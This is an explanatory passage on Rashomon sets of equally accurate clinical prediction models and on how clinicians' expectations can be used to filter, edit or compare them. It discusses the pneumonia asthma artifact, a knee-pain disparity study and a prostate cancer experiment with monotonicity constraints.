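A *generalized additive model* (GAM) sums one curve per input, so a clinician can see how each input affects the prediction. The curves can take infinitely many shapes, so it is impossible to list every equally accurate GAM. Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead approximate the set of these models. The PRAXIS paper by Heile and colleagues describes Zhong's method as sampling from a convex region around the best weights.

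The shape of this region follows from basic calculus. If each curve is a series of steps, the model is a list of weights w, one for each step. At the best weights w* the loss has zero slope, so nearby it is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. The near-best models are those with L(w) ≤ L(w*) + ε, which gives

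(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2ε

The good models form an ellipsoid, and a computer can draw as many models from it as clinicians want to see. The ellipsoid is long in the directions where the records provide little information, so experts have the most freedom to choose there. For instance, if two inputs carry overlapping information, raising one curve and lowering the other barely changes the predictions. It is also easy to require that a curve never fall, because each step's weight only has to be at least as large as the one before. The program can look for the best weights under this condition, adjusting all the other curves as needed.

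The set of good neural networks can't be listed in full or described by a single ellipsoid, so researchers sample from it. The simplest way is to train the same network many times from different random starting weights. *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from one trained model and adds a layer that alters the inputs before they reach it. Each version of this layer that keeps the loss within the tolerance gives another model in the set. This takes less computation than retraining, but all the sampled models are variations on the first one. With either method, failing to find an acceptable model in the sample doesn't show that none exists.

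### Filtering by a rule

Once a hospital has the set of good models, it can turn its clinicians' expectations into rules and remove every model that breaks one. It can collect the rules through interviews or a survey, as a prostate cancer study described below did. If the models are a list of trees, a program can check them in a simple loop. To check that predicted risk never falls with age, the program compares each pair of leaves that a patient could move between just by getting older. A tree with four levels has at most 16 leaves, so there are at most 120 pairs.

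Suppose a hospital has tested five models on 10,000 past patients and set ε = 0.01. Its clinicians require that predicted risk never fall as age rises and that a certain lung disease not lower the predicted risk.

| Model | Error rate | Within ε of the best? | Meets the age rule? | Meets the lung disease rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 0.156 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0.153 | yes | yes | yes |
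| D | 0.159 | yes | no | no |
| E | 0.164 | no | yes | yes |

Only model C remains. It made 30 more mistakes than A, the model that did best on the historical data, but that gap could easily be due to chance if the two models disagree about 500 patients, as in the earlier example.

The result depends on the tolerance. With ε = 0.002, no model would pass, and with ε = 0.015, model E would pass as well. The hospital should therefore fix the tolerance and the rules before anyone sees which models pass, or people may adjust them until their favourite model passes. It should also test model C on patients whose records were not used to choose it.

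### Reviewing the set

Clinicians often cannot state all their expectations in advance, and may recognise a bad model only when they see it. *TIMBERTREK* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that lets people browse a Rashomon set of trees. The program draws the set as concentric rings, with each tree's first question in the innermost ring and its second in the next. A segment's size reflects how many trees follow that path. Users can click on a segment to see only those trees, open several trees side by side, and save the ones they like with a comment.

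The paper's main example is a set of 1,365 trees for the COMPAS data. More than half of the trees start with a question about prior crimes, and all of them use prior crimes somewhere. Excluding age and sex leaves 33 trees. Browsing the trees this way quickly shows which preferences a user can apply without losing accuracy. But the paper's two scenarios are hypothetical, so they are not evidence that real experts choose better models with the program. Leaving out age and sex is also a decision about fairness, which does not depend on whether those variables predict reoffending.

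Even 33 trees may be too many for a busy clinician to read. Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, propose an algorithm, Rashomon_DETECT, that picks out a few models that behave as differently as possible. It can compare models of any type:

1. For each model and each input, the program draws a curve of the average prediction. To get the point for age 60, it sets every patient's age to 60, leaves their other inputs alone and averages the predictions.
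2. It compares two models' curves for the same input by the share of the range where they move in different directions, for instance where one rises and the other falls. The researchers call this the Profile Disparity Index. It is 0 if the curves always move in the same direction and 1 if they never do.
3. It starts a shortlist with the most accurate model, then adds the model that differs most from it on average over all inputs.
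4. It keeps adding the model that differs most on average from those already on the shortlist, until the list has the number of models that the user requested.

The researchers developed this method using data from 101 adults with hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and often fatal inflammatory syndrome. The models predicted whether a patient would survive for six months. The best, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.81, and the set included nine or ten models (the paper's counts differ) with AUCs above 0.77. The shortlist contained this random forest and two boosted-tree models. They differed most in how they used platelet count and APTT, a measure of clotting time. Both boosted models predicted a 70–80% chance of survival for patients with normal clotting times and less than 60% when clotting took over 40 seconds. The researchers, who include physicians, considered the boosted models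 better on APTT because slow clotting can lead to fatal bleeding.

This is a good example of a medical reason to prefer a model that scored slightly lower. But with so few patients, the AUCs are very uncertain, and nobody checked the preference on new patients. The index also has a weakness that matters for trees. It counts a flat stretch as different from a rising one, so two models that both predict higher risk at higher ages can look very different if one rises in steps and the other smoothly. Because the algorithm selects for extremes, it may leave out a moderate model that clinicians would have liked best. It seems most useful for finding how the models differ, after which clinicians can write a rule and apply it to the whole set of models.

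### Editing a curve

Clinicians can edit the curves of a GAM directly instead of searching for a model with acceptable ones. GAM Changer, an interactive editor, lets a user select part of a curve and move it, flatten it or force it to rise. The pneumonia model in the case reports below is the usual example of a model that needs such edits.

Editing a model guarantees the behaviour the clinicians asked for, but not the accuracy. The edited model may no longer be in the Rashomon set, so the hospital has to score it again. Suppose 5% of past patients had a certain lung disease, 5% of those with the disease died, and the model correctly gives each of them a 5% risk. The clinicians think intensive treatment explains this low rate, so they raise the risk to 12%. Log loss, a common measure of loss for probabilities, is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to what actually happened). The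 edit raises it from 0.199 to 0.227 for patients with the disease, but by only 0.0014 averaged over all patients, well within a tolerance of 0.01. If 40% of patients had the disease, the same edit would add 0.012 and take the model out of the set.

An overall score is therefore a weak check on edits that affect few patients, because a bad edit to the curve for a rare disease would pass as easily as a good one. Scoring the affected group separately shows how far the edit departs from the records, but it can't establish whether the edit is right, because the clinicians made it on the grounds that the records are misleading. The example also shows why sampled GAMs need re-scoring, since the ellipsoid formula would put the increase at 0.0011, about a quarter too low.

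Editing a curve can leave part of the disease's apparent protective effect in place if another input, such as a drug that only these patients take, also lowers the predicted risk. The edit above also raises the average predicted risk, so the hospital may want to recalibrate the model afterwards. Choosing a model from the set of good GAMs avoids some of these problems, because the other curves can adjust when one changes. But if they adjust to fit misleading records, they can bring back part of the effect that the clinicians removed.

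### Learning from comparisons and rankings

Clinicians may find it easier to say which of two predictions looks better than to say what a coefficient should be. *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) uses such comparisons in a two-stage method. First, an algorithm learns from past outcomes which inputs matter. The Lasso, for example, sets most coefficients to zero and may leave only a handful out of thousands. People's comparisons then determine the size of the remaining coefficients.

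The second stage works like a guessing game in which some of the answers are wrong. Suppose a coefficient is somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and an expert gives the right answer 80% of the time. The program asks the expert to compare two values on either side of 0.5. If the expert prefers the higher one, the program puts a probability of 0.8 on the upper half and 0.2 on the lower half. The point with equal probability on both sides moves to about 0.69, so the next question compares values around 0.69. Each answer shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out, so later answers can correct a mistake. In practice, experts would compare predictions for chosen cases, since few people have opinions about coefficients.

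If experts do better than guessing on every question, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of coefficients but only with the logarithm of the required precision. Comparisons are worth buying when recorded outcomes are noisy and experts compare accurately. Cao and Bayati tested the method on crowdfunding projects, predicting success from about 9,800 inputs. On a fixed budget, replacing some outcome labels with comparisons improved accuracy when labels were scarce but reduced it when they were plentiful. The comparisons came first from simulated evaluators and then from language models. A separate study with online workers measured how noisy people's answers are.

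For a hospital, the main difficulty is the assumption about errors, because averaging removes random mistakes but not a mistaken belief that all the clinicians share. If they all wrongly think a drug is dangerous, more comparisons will only narrow the program's estimate around the wrong coefficient. The method also refines a model instead of choosing one from a set, so the hospital has to check the result against past records, as it would after editing a GAM.

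EXAGREE represents preferences as a ranking of the inputs by importance. It first samples near-best models and trains a small network to predict how much each model relies on each input. It then uses this network to search for the model whose ranking correlates best with the one a person wants. Li and colleagues report better agreement on six datasets without a loss of accuracy. However, in the comparisons they describe, some of the "stakeholder" rankings came from a logistic regression, so the results provide little evidence about the preferences of real experts.

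They also prove that a perfect match may not exist. If every good model relies more on blood pressure than on age, none of them can match a ranking that puts age first. A ranking is also a poor way for clinicians to object that an effect has the wrong direction. If they rank the lung disease third, they could get a model in which it is the third most important input but lowers the predicted risk. EXAGREE has an optional term for the direction of each effect, which a hospital would need to use.

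### When no model fits or the experts disagree

If no model passes the clinicians' rules, the hospital should first check whether it searched a complete list of models or only a sample. A sample may have missed a model that passes, but a complete list of accurate trees shows that none of that size and with those cut points does. The hospital should then drop the rules one at a time to see which one is preventing any model from passing. Often a single rule will be responsible, as with prior crimes in the COMPAS trees.

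The hospital can then train the best model that obeys this rule, ignoring the tolerance, and measure the loss in accuracy. This loss is the δ in the break-even rule above, so the clinicians can discuss whether their reasons justify it. A large loss means the records strongly contradict the rule. Either the rule is wrong or the records contain a strong artifact, and someone should check individual patients' records to find out which. Adding a missing input, such as the treatment each patient received, may remove the conflict.

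Disagreements between experts are often not worth resolving when the models they prefer make nearly the same predictions. When the predictions differ more, the hospital could apply only the rules that everyone accepts and look for outside evidence on the rest. EXAGREE finds a separate model for each person, which might suit analysts who want to understand the data. This would work badly on a ward, because a patient's predicted risk would depend on who was on duty. A vote is simple but can mislead when the clinicians trained in the same place and share the same assumptions.

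### Using several models and abstaining

A hospital could run several good models instead of choosing one, accept a prediction only when they all agree, and send the other cases to a clinician. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tests this on five kinds of medical image. The researchers trained 1,500 networks in groups of 50, and within each group only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. The share of images on which any of the 50 networks disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one type of network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

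The researchers then formed ensembles of two, five and ten networks that made a prediction only if all members agreed. For ResNet50, a common type of network, the table shows how often two single networks gave the same prediction and how often two ensembles of ten did. The ensemble figures cover only images on which the first ensemble made a prediction. The researchers describe these figures as conservative because the second ensemble sometimes abstained.

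| Images | Test images | Two single networks agree | Two ensembles of ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Chest X-ray | 500 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Retinal (OCT) scans | 1,000 | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 90.0% | 87.9% |

Agreement improved on four of the five. The ensembles made no prediction for some images, but the predictions they did make were more often correct. The gains are modest, and the paper did not study what happens when clinicians take over the cases without a prediction. Where a larger network was clearly more accurate, it also reduced disagreement. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points.

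Abstaining is a sensible response to underspecification, but it helps much less with artifacts. All the networks misclassified some of the same chest X-rays, and an ensemble gives confident wrong answers in such cases. The networks in a group learn from the same images, so if surgeons' ink marks predict cancer in those images, every network may learn to rely on them. The networks would then agree, and the ensemble would not abstain. Clinicians' objections are most valuable when the networks share a flaw like this.

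A hospital can use both methods by removing the models that break its clinicians' rules and building the ensemble from the rest. If none of the remaining models' predicted risks fall with age, their average won't either. An ensemble that gives a prediction only when all its models agree also cannot switch from "high risk" to "low risk" as a patient gets older, although it may abstain at some ages.

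## Case reports: accurate models that experts refused

Clinicians can object to a flaw in a model only if someone can see it. In the best-known case of experts refusing an accurate model, researchers in the 1990s wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home with antibiotics, rather than in hospital at many times the cost. They found a dangerous pattern in a model they could read, and concluded that a more accurate model they couldn't read must contain it too.

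### The pneumonia models

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% died. The records included 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma.

The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They mainly wanted to know whether a model could identify patients at very low risk, so they measured death rates among the patients with the lowest predicted risk, in groups ranging from the lowest 10% to the lowest 60%. For each group size, the death rates for the eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Among the 30% with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% died, whichever model was used. The researchers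 estimated that a future study would need between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show that another model differed from logistic regression.

The neural network has a clearer lead in later accounts. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, its lead was about 0.02. The larger gap matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a study of 2,287 other patients, some treated at home. The models in that study predicted deaths, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care.

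The gap of 0.09 probably overstates how much accuracy the team gave up by choosing logistic regression. In the 2005 study, the regression scored 0.828 after training on 1,200 patients but 0.774 after training on 1,601. The researchers suggest how they selected variables may have caused the drop. A rule-based model that people could read scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's 0.863.

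### The asthma rule

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the readable model, which they trained on the same 14,199 patients, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. It consists of rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". The project's clinicians wanted the death rate among patients labelled low-risk to be no more than about 1%. One version of the model met this standard. It labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. All 1,521 had been in hospital, so the 1% was their risk *with* hospital care.

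Neither this paper nor the 1997 one mentions a rule about asthma. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, described it in accounts published about 20 years later. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule-based model learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of death than other patients.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked its doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. They reasoned that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals admit them at once, possibly straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The 2015 paper states as fact that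 asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, but neither account reports how many did.

The project team then decided not to use the neural network on real patients. Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the network, but the team assumed it had learned the pattern because the rule-based model had. The inference is reasonable, since both models learned from the same kind of records, but comparing the network's predictions for otherwise identical patients with and without asthma would have given stronger evidence.

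The team could have fixed the network's treatment of asthma, for instance by removing that input or retraining without asthmatic patients. Caruana and colleagues say the team rejected the network because it might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get unusually intensive care and so appear to be at low risk.

In the pneumonia case, logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk. The team preferred it because a person could find the weight on asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive. Both models had the flaw, so the case doesn't show experts choosing a sound model over a flawed one, although people often describe it as a victory for medical knowledge over accuracy.

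### What the later model revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on the same 14,199 patients, along with a version that adds terms for ten pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The GAM had an AUC of 0.854 and the version with pairs had 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time it was visible on a graph and could be redrawn, as users of GAM Changer now do.

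The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana's 2017 account also lists heart disease. He and his colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients had lower risk because they get care earlier and more aggressively. They recommended investigating further before removing or editing the terms.

This supports the team's reason for refusing the network, because repairing only the asthma problem would probably have left the others in place. But readability alone was not enough to expose these patterns, since the team had a readable logistic regression in the 1990s and still did not notice them. The regression used 20 of the 46 inputs and may have left the patterns out, or perhaps nobody questioned them.

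The chest pain pattern may not be an artifact. The 1997 paper has no input called "history of chest pain". Where that input would be, Cooper and colleagues list *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If this is the same input under another name, patients' habit of seeking care explains the pattern less well. The pain might instead bring people to hospital early, or it might be more common in less deadly kinds of pneumonia. In the second case, the pattern would be useful medical information, and removing it would make the model worse.

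### When the same prediction is right and wrong

The asthma pattern accurately describes what happened, but it's harmful for deciding whom to admit. An example with invented figures shows how both can be true. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 pneumonia patients, including 1,000 with asthma, and sends all 1,000 of them to intensive care.

| Patients | Number | Deaths under present care | Deaths if sent home |
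|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Without asthma | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | unknown |

The hospital's model gives each asthmatic a 7% risk of death. An analyst recalibrates it with a separate adjustment for asthmatics, which lowers the prediction to 5% to match the rate in the records. Refitting the model would give the same prediction. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home the asthmatics and keeps everyone else, and deaths among asthmatics rise from 50 to 200.

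Suppose the hospital only wants to forecast how many patients will die next year if care stays the same. The recalibrated model forecasts 50 + 900 = 950 deaths, which is correct. A model that followed the doctors and gave asthmatics a 20% risk would forecast 1,100, which is 150 too many.

The two uses require different probabilities:

P(death | asthma, present care) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.20

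The records show only what happens under normal care, so they favour the history-best model even when the hospital needs to know the risk without that care. Caruana makes the same point about an insurer, which should use the asthma pattern to set prices because it wants to predict what will happen under normal care. Giving asthmatics a 20% risk adds 0.0094 to the average log loss over all patients, so the expert-aligned model would barely fall within a Rashomon set with a tolerance of 0.01.

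The break-even rule above uses π for the chance that a disputed pattern fails in use. For the admission decision, π is close to 1, because sending asthmatics home removes the treatment that kept them alive. Acting on the model's prediction therefore makes it false, which also affects later attempts to refit the model.

The doctors don't need to know the 20% figure to prevent this, because any predicted risk of 8% or more keeps the asthmatics in hospital. A model that ignored asthma would also keep them there if it gave them the average risk of 9.5%. It is much easier to judge which side of the threshold a group belongs on than to estimate a death rate nobody has observed.

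Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach to pneumonia assumes that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Their 2005 study made a similar assumption. Its network classified 394 of 686 test patients as suitable for home treatment, and only five of the 394 had a severe outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, so nobody knew how those patients would have fared at home. The assumption is plausible for most mild cases, but it fails for groups like asthmatics, whose risk is low because of the hospital treatment they receive.

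### When the data corrected the experts

Records can also show that a medical belief is wrong. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis, a wearing of the joint, tend to report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, this had led some people to wonder whether causes outside the knee, such as stress, made the pain worse.

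Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, tested this with 36,369 observations from 4,172 people, each of one knee at one time. Black patients had severe pain in 58% of their observations, compared with 38% of observations for all patients. Their pain averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale.

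The researchers trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades, as most such models are, would also miss whatever the radiologists miss. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, describes how they trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295. They then compared patients with equally damaged knees, judging damage first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction, and measured how much of the racial gap in pain disappeared in each case.

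The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network for 43%, or about 1 point and 4.6 points of a 10.6-point gap. The ratio between the two percentages, 4.7, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 11.8 according to slides from the National Academies. According to the same slides, the network explained 2.0 times as much of the gap by income as the radiologists' grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education. Among patients with severe pain, using the network's severity measure would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for treatment.

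A hospital that required its model to agree with radiologists would have rejected this network and kept a measure that missed damage in Black patients' knees. However, the study doesn't describe an actual refusal, and the network left more than half of the gap unexplained. Even if an X-ray can predict pain, the pain may not come from the knee, because the image may contain other information related to pain, such as signs of the patient's weight. Image models elsewhere have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

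Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't match the predicted risk. Doctors can see things that the records omit, such as how ill a patient looks, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the doctor was wrong. The researchers therefore used patients' later outcomes to judge whether the doctors had made mistakes or known more than the model.

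They found that doctors made mistakes in both directions, testing many patients whose risk was predictably low and who did not benefit, and leaving others untested whose risk was predictably high. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, estimates that up to 90% of tests are wasted and proposes redirecting some of them to high-risk patients who now go untested.

A natural experiment confirmed the findings. Some hospital shifts test more patients, and patients have little control over which shift they arrive in, so patients on different shifts should be similar. If patients with a high predicted risk do better on shifts that test more, the extra tests probably helped them. The extra tests were probably wasted on low-risk patients if those patients do no better. This is stronger evidence than the pneumonia team had about asthma, because it compares similar patients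 who received different care.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also offer suggestive evidence that doctors err because they use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain. An expert-aligned model for this task might well repeat these mistakes.

### Which cases get published

The break-even rule depends on how often experts are right when they refuse a model. We can't estimate this from published cases, because researchers may write up justified refusals more often than mistaken ones. Suppose hospitals refuse 100 models and are right about 50 of them. If researchers write up 20 of the justified refusals and one of the mistaken ones, 20 of the 21 published cases will support the experts, even though the experts were right only half the time.

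Mistaken refusals are especially hard to find because a refused model is never used on patients. No one knows how many patients the pneumonia network would have harmed, or how many it would have helped by being more accurate than the regression. Cases in which a hospital quietly deployed a model with an odd pattern are also missing. A hospital that sees no harm from such a model has little to write about, and it may fail to notice harm that does occur.

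Selection can also favour the data, because a paper showing that doctors misjudge heart attacks is more interesting than one showing that they judge them well. Caruana told the *North Carolina Medical Journal* that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. This is a general impression from long experience with such models, not a count. The cases are better evidence of how artifacts and medical errors arise than of how common either is.

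### Telling an artifact from a discovery

A hospital that finds a surprising pattern therefore has to investigate it directly, and should first check whether it is due to chance. Caruana and colleagues' graph of pneumonia risk by age has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100. They think the drop is probably not real, since very few patients were that old. They suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. The jump at 67 looks more reliable, and they speculate that retirement may have changed people's health insurance or how soon they sought care.

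If the pattern persists, clinicians and data staff can try to trace its mechanism by asking who recorded the information and what happened to the patient between arrival and outcome. For instance, the pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients whose records contained no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors don't order the test for patients who seem healthy. But according to the 1997 paper, the database used the same code for missing and normal results, so the pattern may partly reflect healthy kidneys. If the hospital starts testing everyone, only the part that comes from doctors' choices will disappear.

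Doctors can probably think of a plausible mechanism for almost any pattern, so the hospital should also check whether treatment differed. If the doctors are right about asthma, the records should show that asthmatics arrived earlier or went to intensive care more often. If asthmatics did neither, the explanation fails, and asthma may be protective for some other reason.

The most useful comparison is between patients who received the same treatment. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 asthmatics went to intensive care, where 5% of them died, and the other 100 went to an ordinary ward, where 20% of them died. Only 10% of the other patients on that ward died. Asthmatics had a low death rate overall (6.5%), but without intensive care they did worse than other patients, which suggests that the low overall rate was due to their treatment. Doctors probably kept the mildest asthma cases on the ward, so the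 death rate for all asthmatics without intensive care may be even higher than 20%. Comparing patients within intensive care would be misleading, because people without asthma usually go there only when they are very ill.

Sometimes no such comparison is possible. Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease. Its records cannot show what would happen to these patients without aspirin. The hospital needs outside data, for example from a hospital with a different policy or from a period before the policy began. For this reason, the pneumonia researchers planned to use a study that included patients treated at home. Variation between shifts, as in the heart attack study, can also provide a comparison without anyone deliberately changing a treatment.

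What the model predicts and who supplied the training labels also matter. If Pierson and colleagues had trained their network on radiologists' grades, they could not have used it to show that the grades were incomplete. For heart attacks, Obermeyer points out that doctors care about a blocked artery, while a model has to predict some recorded variable, such as the result of a blood test. If that variable exists only for patients whom doctors chose to test, the doctors' choices affect what the model learns.

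While the investigation continues, the hospital has to use some model, and the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. The 2005 pneumonia study estimated that treating a patient cost $7,517 in hospital and at most $421 at home, in 1994 prices. Keeping the 1,000 asthmatics from the earlier example in hospital would cost about $7.1 million more than sending them home, and would prevent 150 deaths if the doctors are right. Even if the doctors had only a 10% chance of being right, the extra spending would be about $470,000 per expected death prevented. Intensive care costs more than an average stay, so the true figure would be higher, but following the doctors would still be a sensible precaution.

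A trial can test the model without sending asthmatics home at random, which would be unethical. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed giving randomly chosen clinicians access to a model's predictions and comparing their patients with other clinicians' patients. The 2005 paper cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which access to a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. A hospital worried about asthma would still need to check the results for asthmatics separately.

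## Experiments: what clinicians choose when they compare models

Published cases of clinicians refusing a model are a selected sample. An experiment avoids this selection by showing clinicians two models and counting every choice. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with prostate cancer models in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They built models with and without rules supplied by clinicians, compared their accuracy, and then asked six clinicians, who did not know how the models differed, to choose between them.

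### Turning expectations into constraints

The data came from an American cancer registry and covered 85,432 men who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiation therapy. The models predicted whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the men were. The models used 23 inputs, including age, cancer stage and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level tends to rise with prostate cancer.

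The researchers excluded men who were still alive at their last recorded follow-up if it was less than ten years after treatment, but kept men who died within ten years. The true survival rate was therefore probably higher than 74.9%. Both kinds of model used the same records, so this matters little for comparing them.

The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each input would affect a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. They identified the inputs on which a majority gave the same direction, discussed these with their main clinical collaborator, and arrived at nine monotonicity constraints. Predicted survival must never rise with age, other illnesses, PSA, any of four measures of cancer stage, or either of two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look.

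The models were boosted trees, built with the program XGBoost. In a constrained model, XGBoost rejects any split on PSA that would predict better survival for men above the cut than for men below it. It also limits later splits so that they can't reverse this order. If predicted survival never rises with PSA in any single tree, it never rises in the sum of the trees.

Without the constraints, the model broke the clinicians' rules even after training on 68,345 men. Its average predicted survival rose and fell as tumour stage, PSA or the secondary Gleason pattern increased. This happened at common values as well as rare ones, so a shortage of patients cannot fully explain it.

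### What the constraints cost

Both models had an AUC of 0.77 on the 17,087 men held out for testing. Rounding could hide a gap of almost 0.01, but a hospital would probably still call the models equally accurate. Vallon and colleagues did not report calibration, so the constrained model might still need recalibrating.

The comparison was then repeated with smaller training sets of 100 to 8,000 men, using 300 random samples of each size. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 men, and the two kinds did equally well with larger samples. The constraints help in small samples because a model trained on so few patients can fit patterns that arose by chance, and the constraints rule out many of these. This could be useful for rare diseases, where a hospital may have records for only a hundred patients.

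The constrained and unconstrained models still behaved differently when they were equally accurate. One measure counts how often the two models disagree in ranking a pair of men from the test set, one who survived and one who died. Two models can disagree about many such pairs and still have equal AUCs if they rank the same number wrongly. This measure and two others fell as the training sets grew, but levelled off above zero. Some of the remaining difference may be ordinary variation between fitted models. The paper does not show how much, because it compares constrained models with unconstrained ones but not two unconstrained models with each other.

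To check whether any nine constraints would have been harmless, the researchers reversed all nine, so that predicted survival could never *fall* with age, PSA or cancer stage. This made accuracy significantly worse at every sample size, which shows that the clinicians were right overall about the direction of these effects. However, the test was easy to pass. If survival really falls with age, the best curve that never falls is a flat line, so the reversed constraints largely prevented the model from using nine medically important inputs.

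The test is much weaker evidence about the bumps that the original constraints smoothed out. A rise in survival from one stage to the next could be real, perhaps because doctors treated the later stage more intensively in ways the registry doesn't record. Removing a small real bump might reduce accuracy too little to notice. These clinicians are probably right more than half the time, which is all the break-even rule requires when historical losses are equal. But the study did not test either model on another hospital's patients or under any other distribution shift, where the choice between them could matter most.

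### SHAP plots

Vallon and colleagues hoped that clinicians could eventually improve a risk model by comparing predictions, as in the method described earlier. This works only if clinicians can tell which prediction comes from the better model. A number such as "62% chance of survival" gives them little to judge, so the researchers showed them *SHAP* plots, which show how much each of the patient's characteristics contributed to a prediction.

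SHAP measures how much each input moves the prediction from the model's average to the prediction for this patient. An input's effect can depend on the order in which inputs are added, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Suppose a model predicts 75% survival on average, 65% if only a man's age is known, 70% if only his PSA is known, and 50% if both are known.

| Order | Contribution of age | Contribution of PSA |
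|---|---|---|
| Age first, then PSA | 65 − 75 = −10 | 50 − 65 = −15 |
| PSA first, then age | 50 − 70 = −20 | 70 − 75 = −5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −15 | −10 |

The SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the prediction for this man: 75 − 15 − 10 = 50. For a model with m inputs, the general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

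A SHAP plot can show that a high PSA raised a patient's predicted survival, which a clinician would find suspicious. But it cannot show most violations of monotonicity, because detecting them requires comparing predictions at different PSA values. For example, a plot for a man with a PSA of 12 does not show that the model would predict better survival if his PSA were 14. Clinicians could see this at once from a curve of predicted survival against PSA, but the experiment did not include one.

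### How the six clinicians chose

For the experiment, the researchers used models trained on only 400 men. With this little training data, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on average but often behaved very differently. The researchers picked nine pairs at random from the quarter whose SHAP values differed most. For each pair, they chose 24 patients, half at random and half from those for whom the two models' SHAP values were furthest apart.

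Each clinician judged 36 of the 216 patients, and no two clinicians judged the same patient. The clinicians first watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions to check that they understood the plots. For each patient, they saw two models' plots side by side in random order, each showing that model's five most important inputs. They chose the prediction they thought was better and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

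The paper's main result is that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two models' SHAP values differed more. SHAP distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' SHAP values for a patient, including the difference between their average predictions. In a logistic regression that allowed for differences between the nine pairs, the coefficient on this distance was 0.2947 (p = 0.031), so the odds of choosing the constrained model rose by a factor of about 1.34 (e^0.2947) for each additional unit. Vallon and colleagues take this as early evidence that clinicians can distinguish the models.

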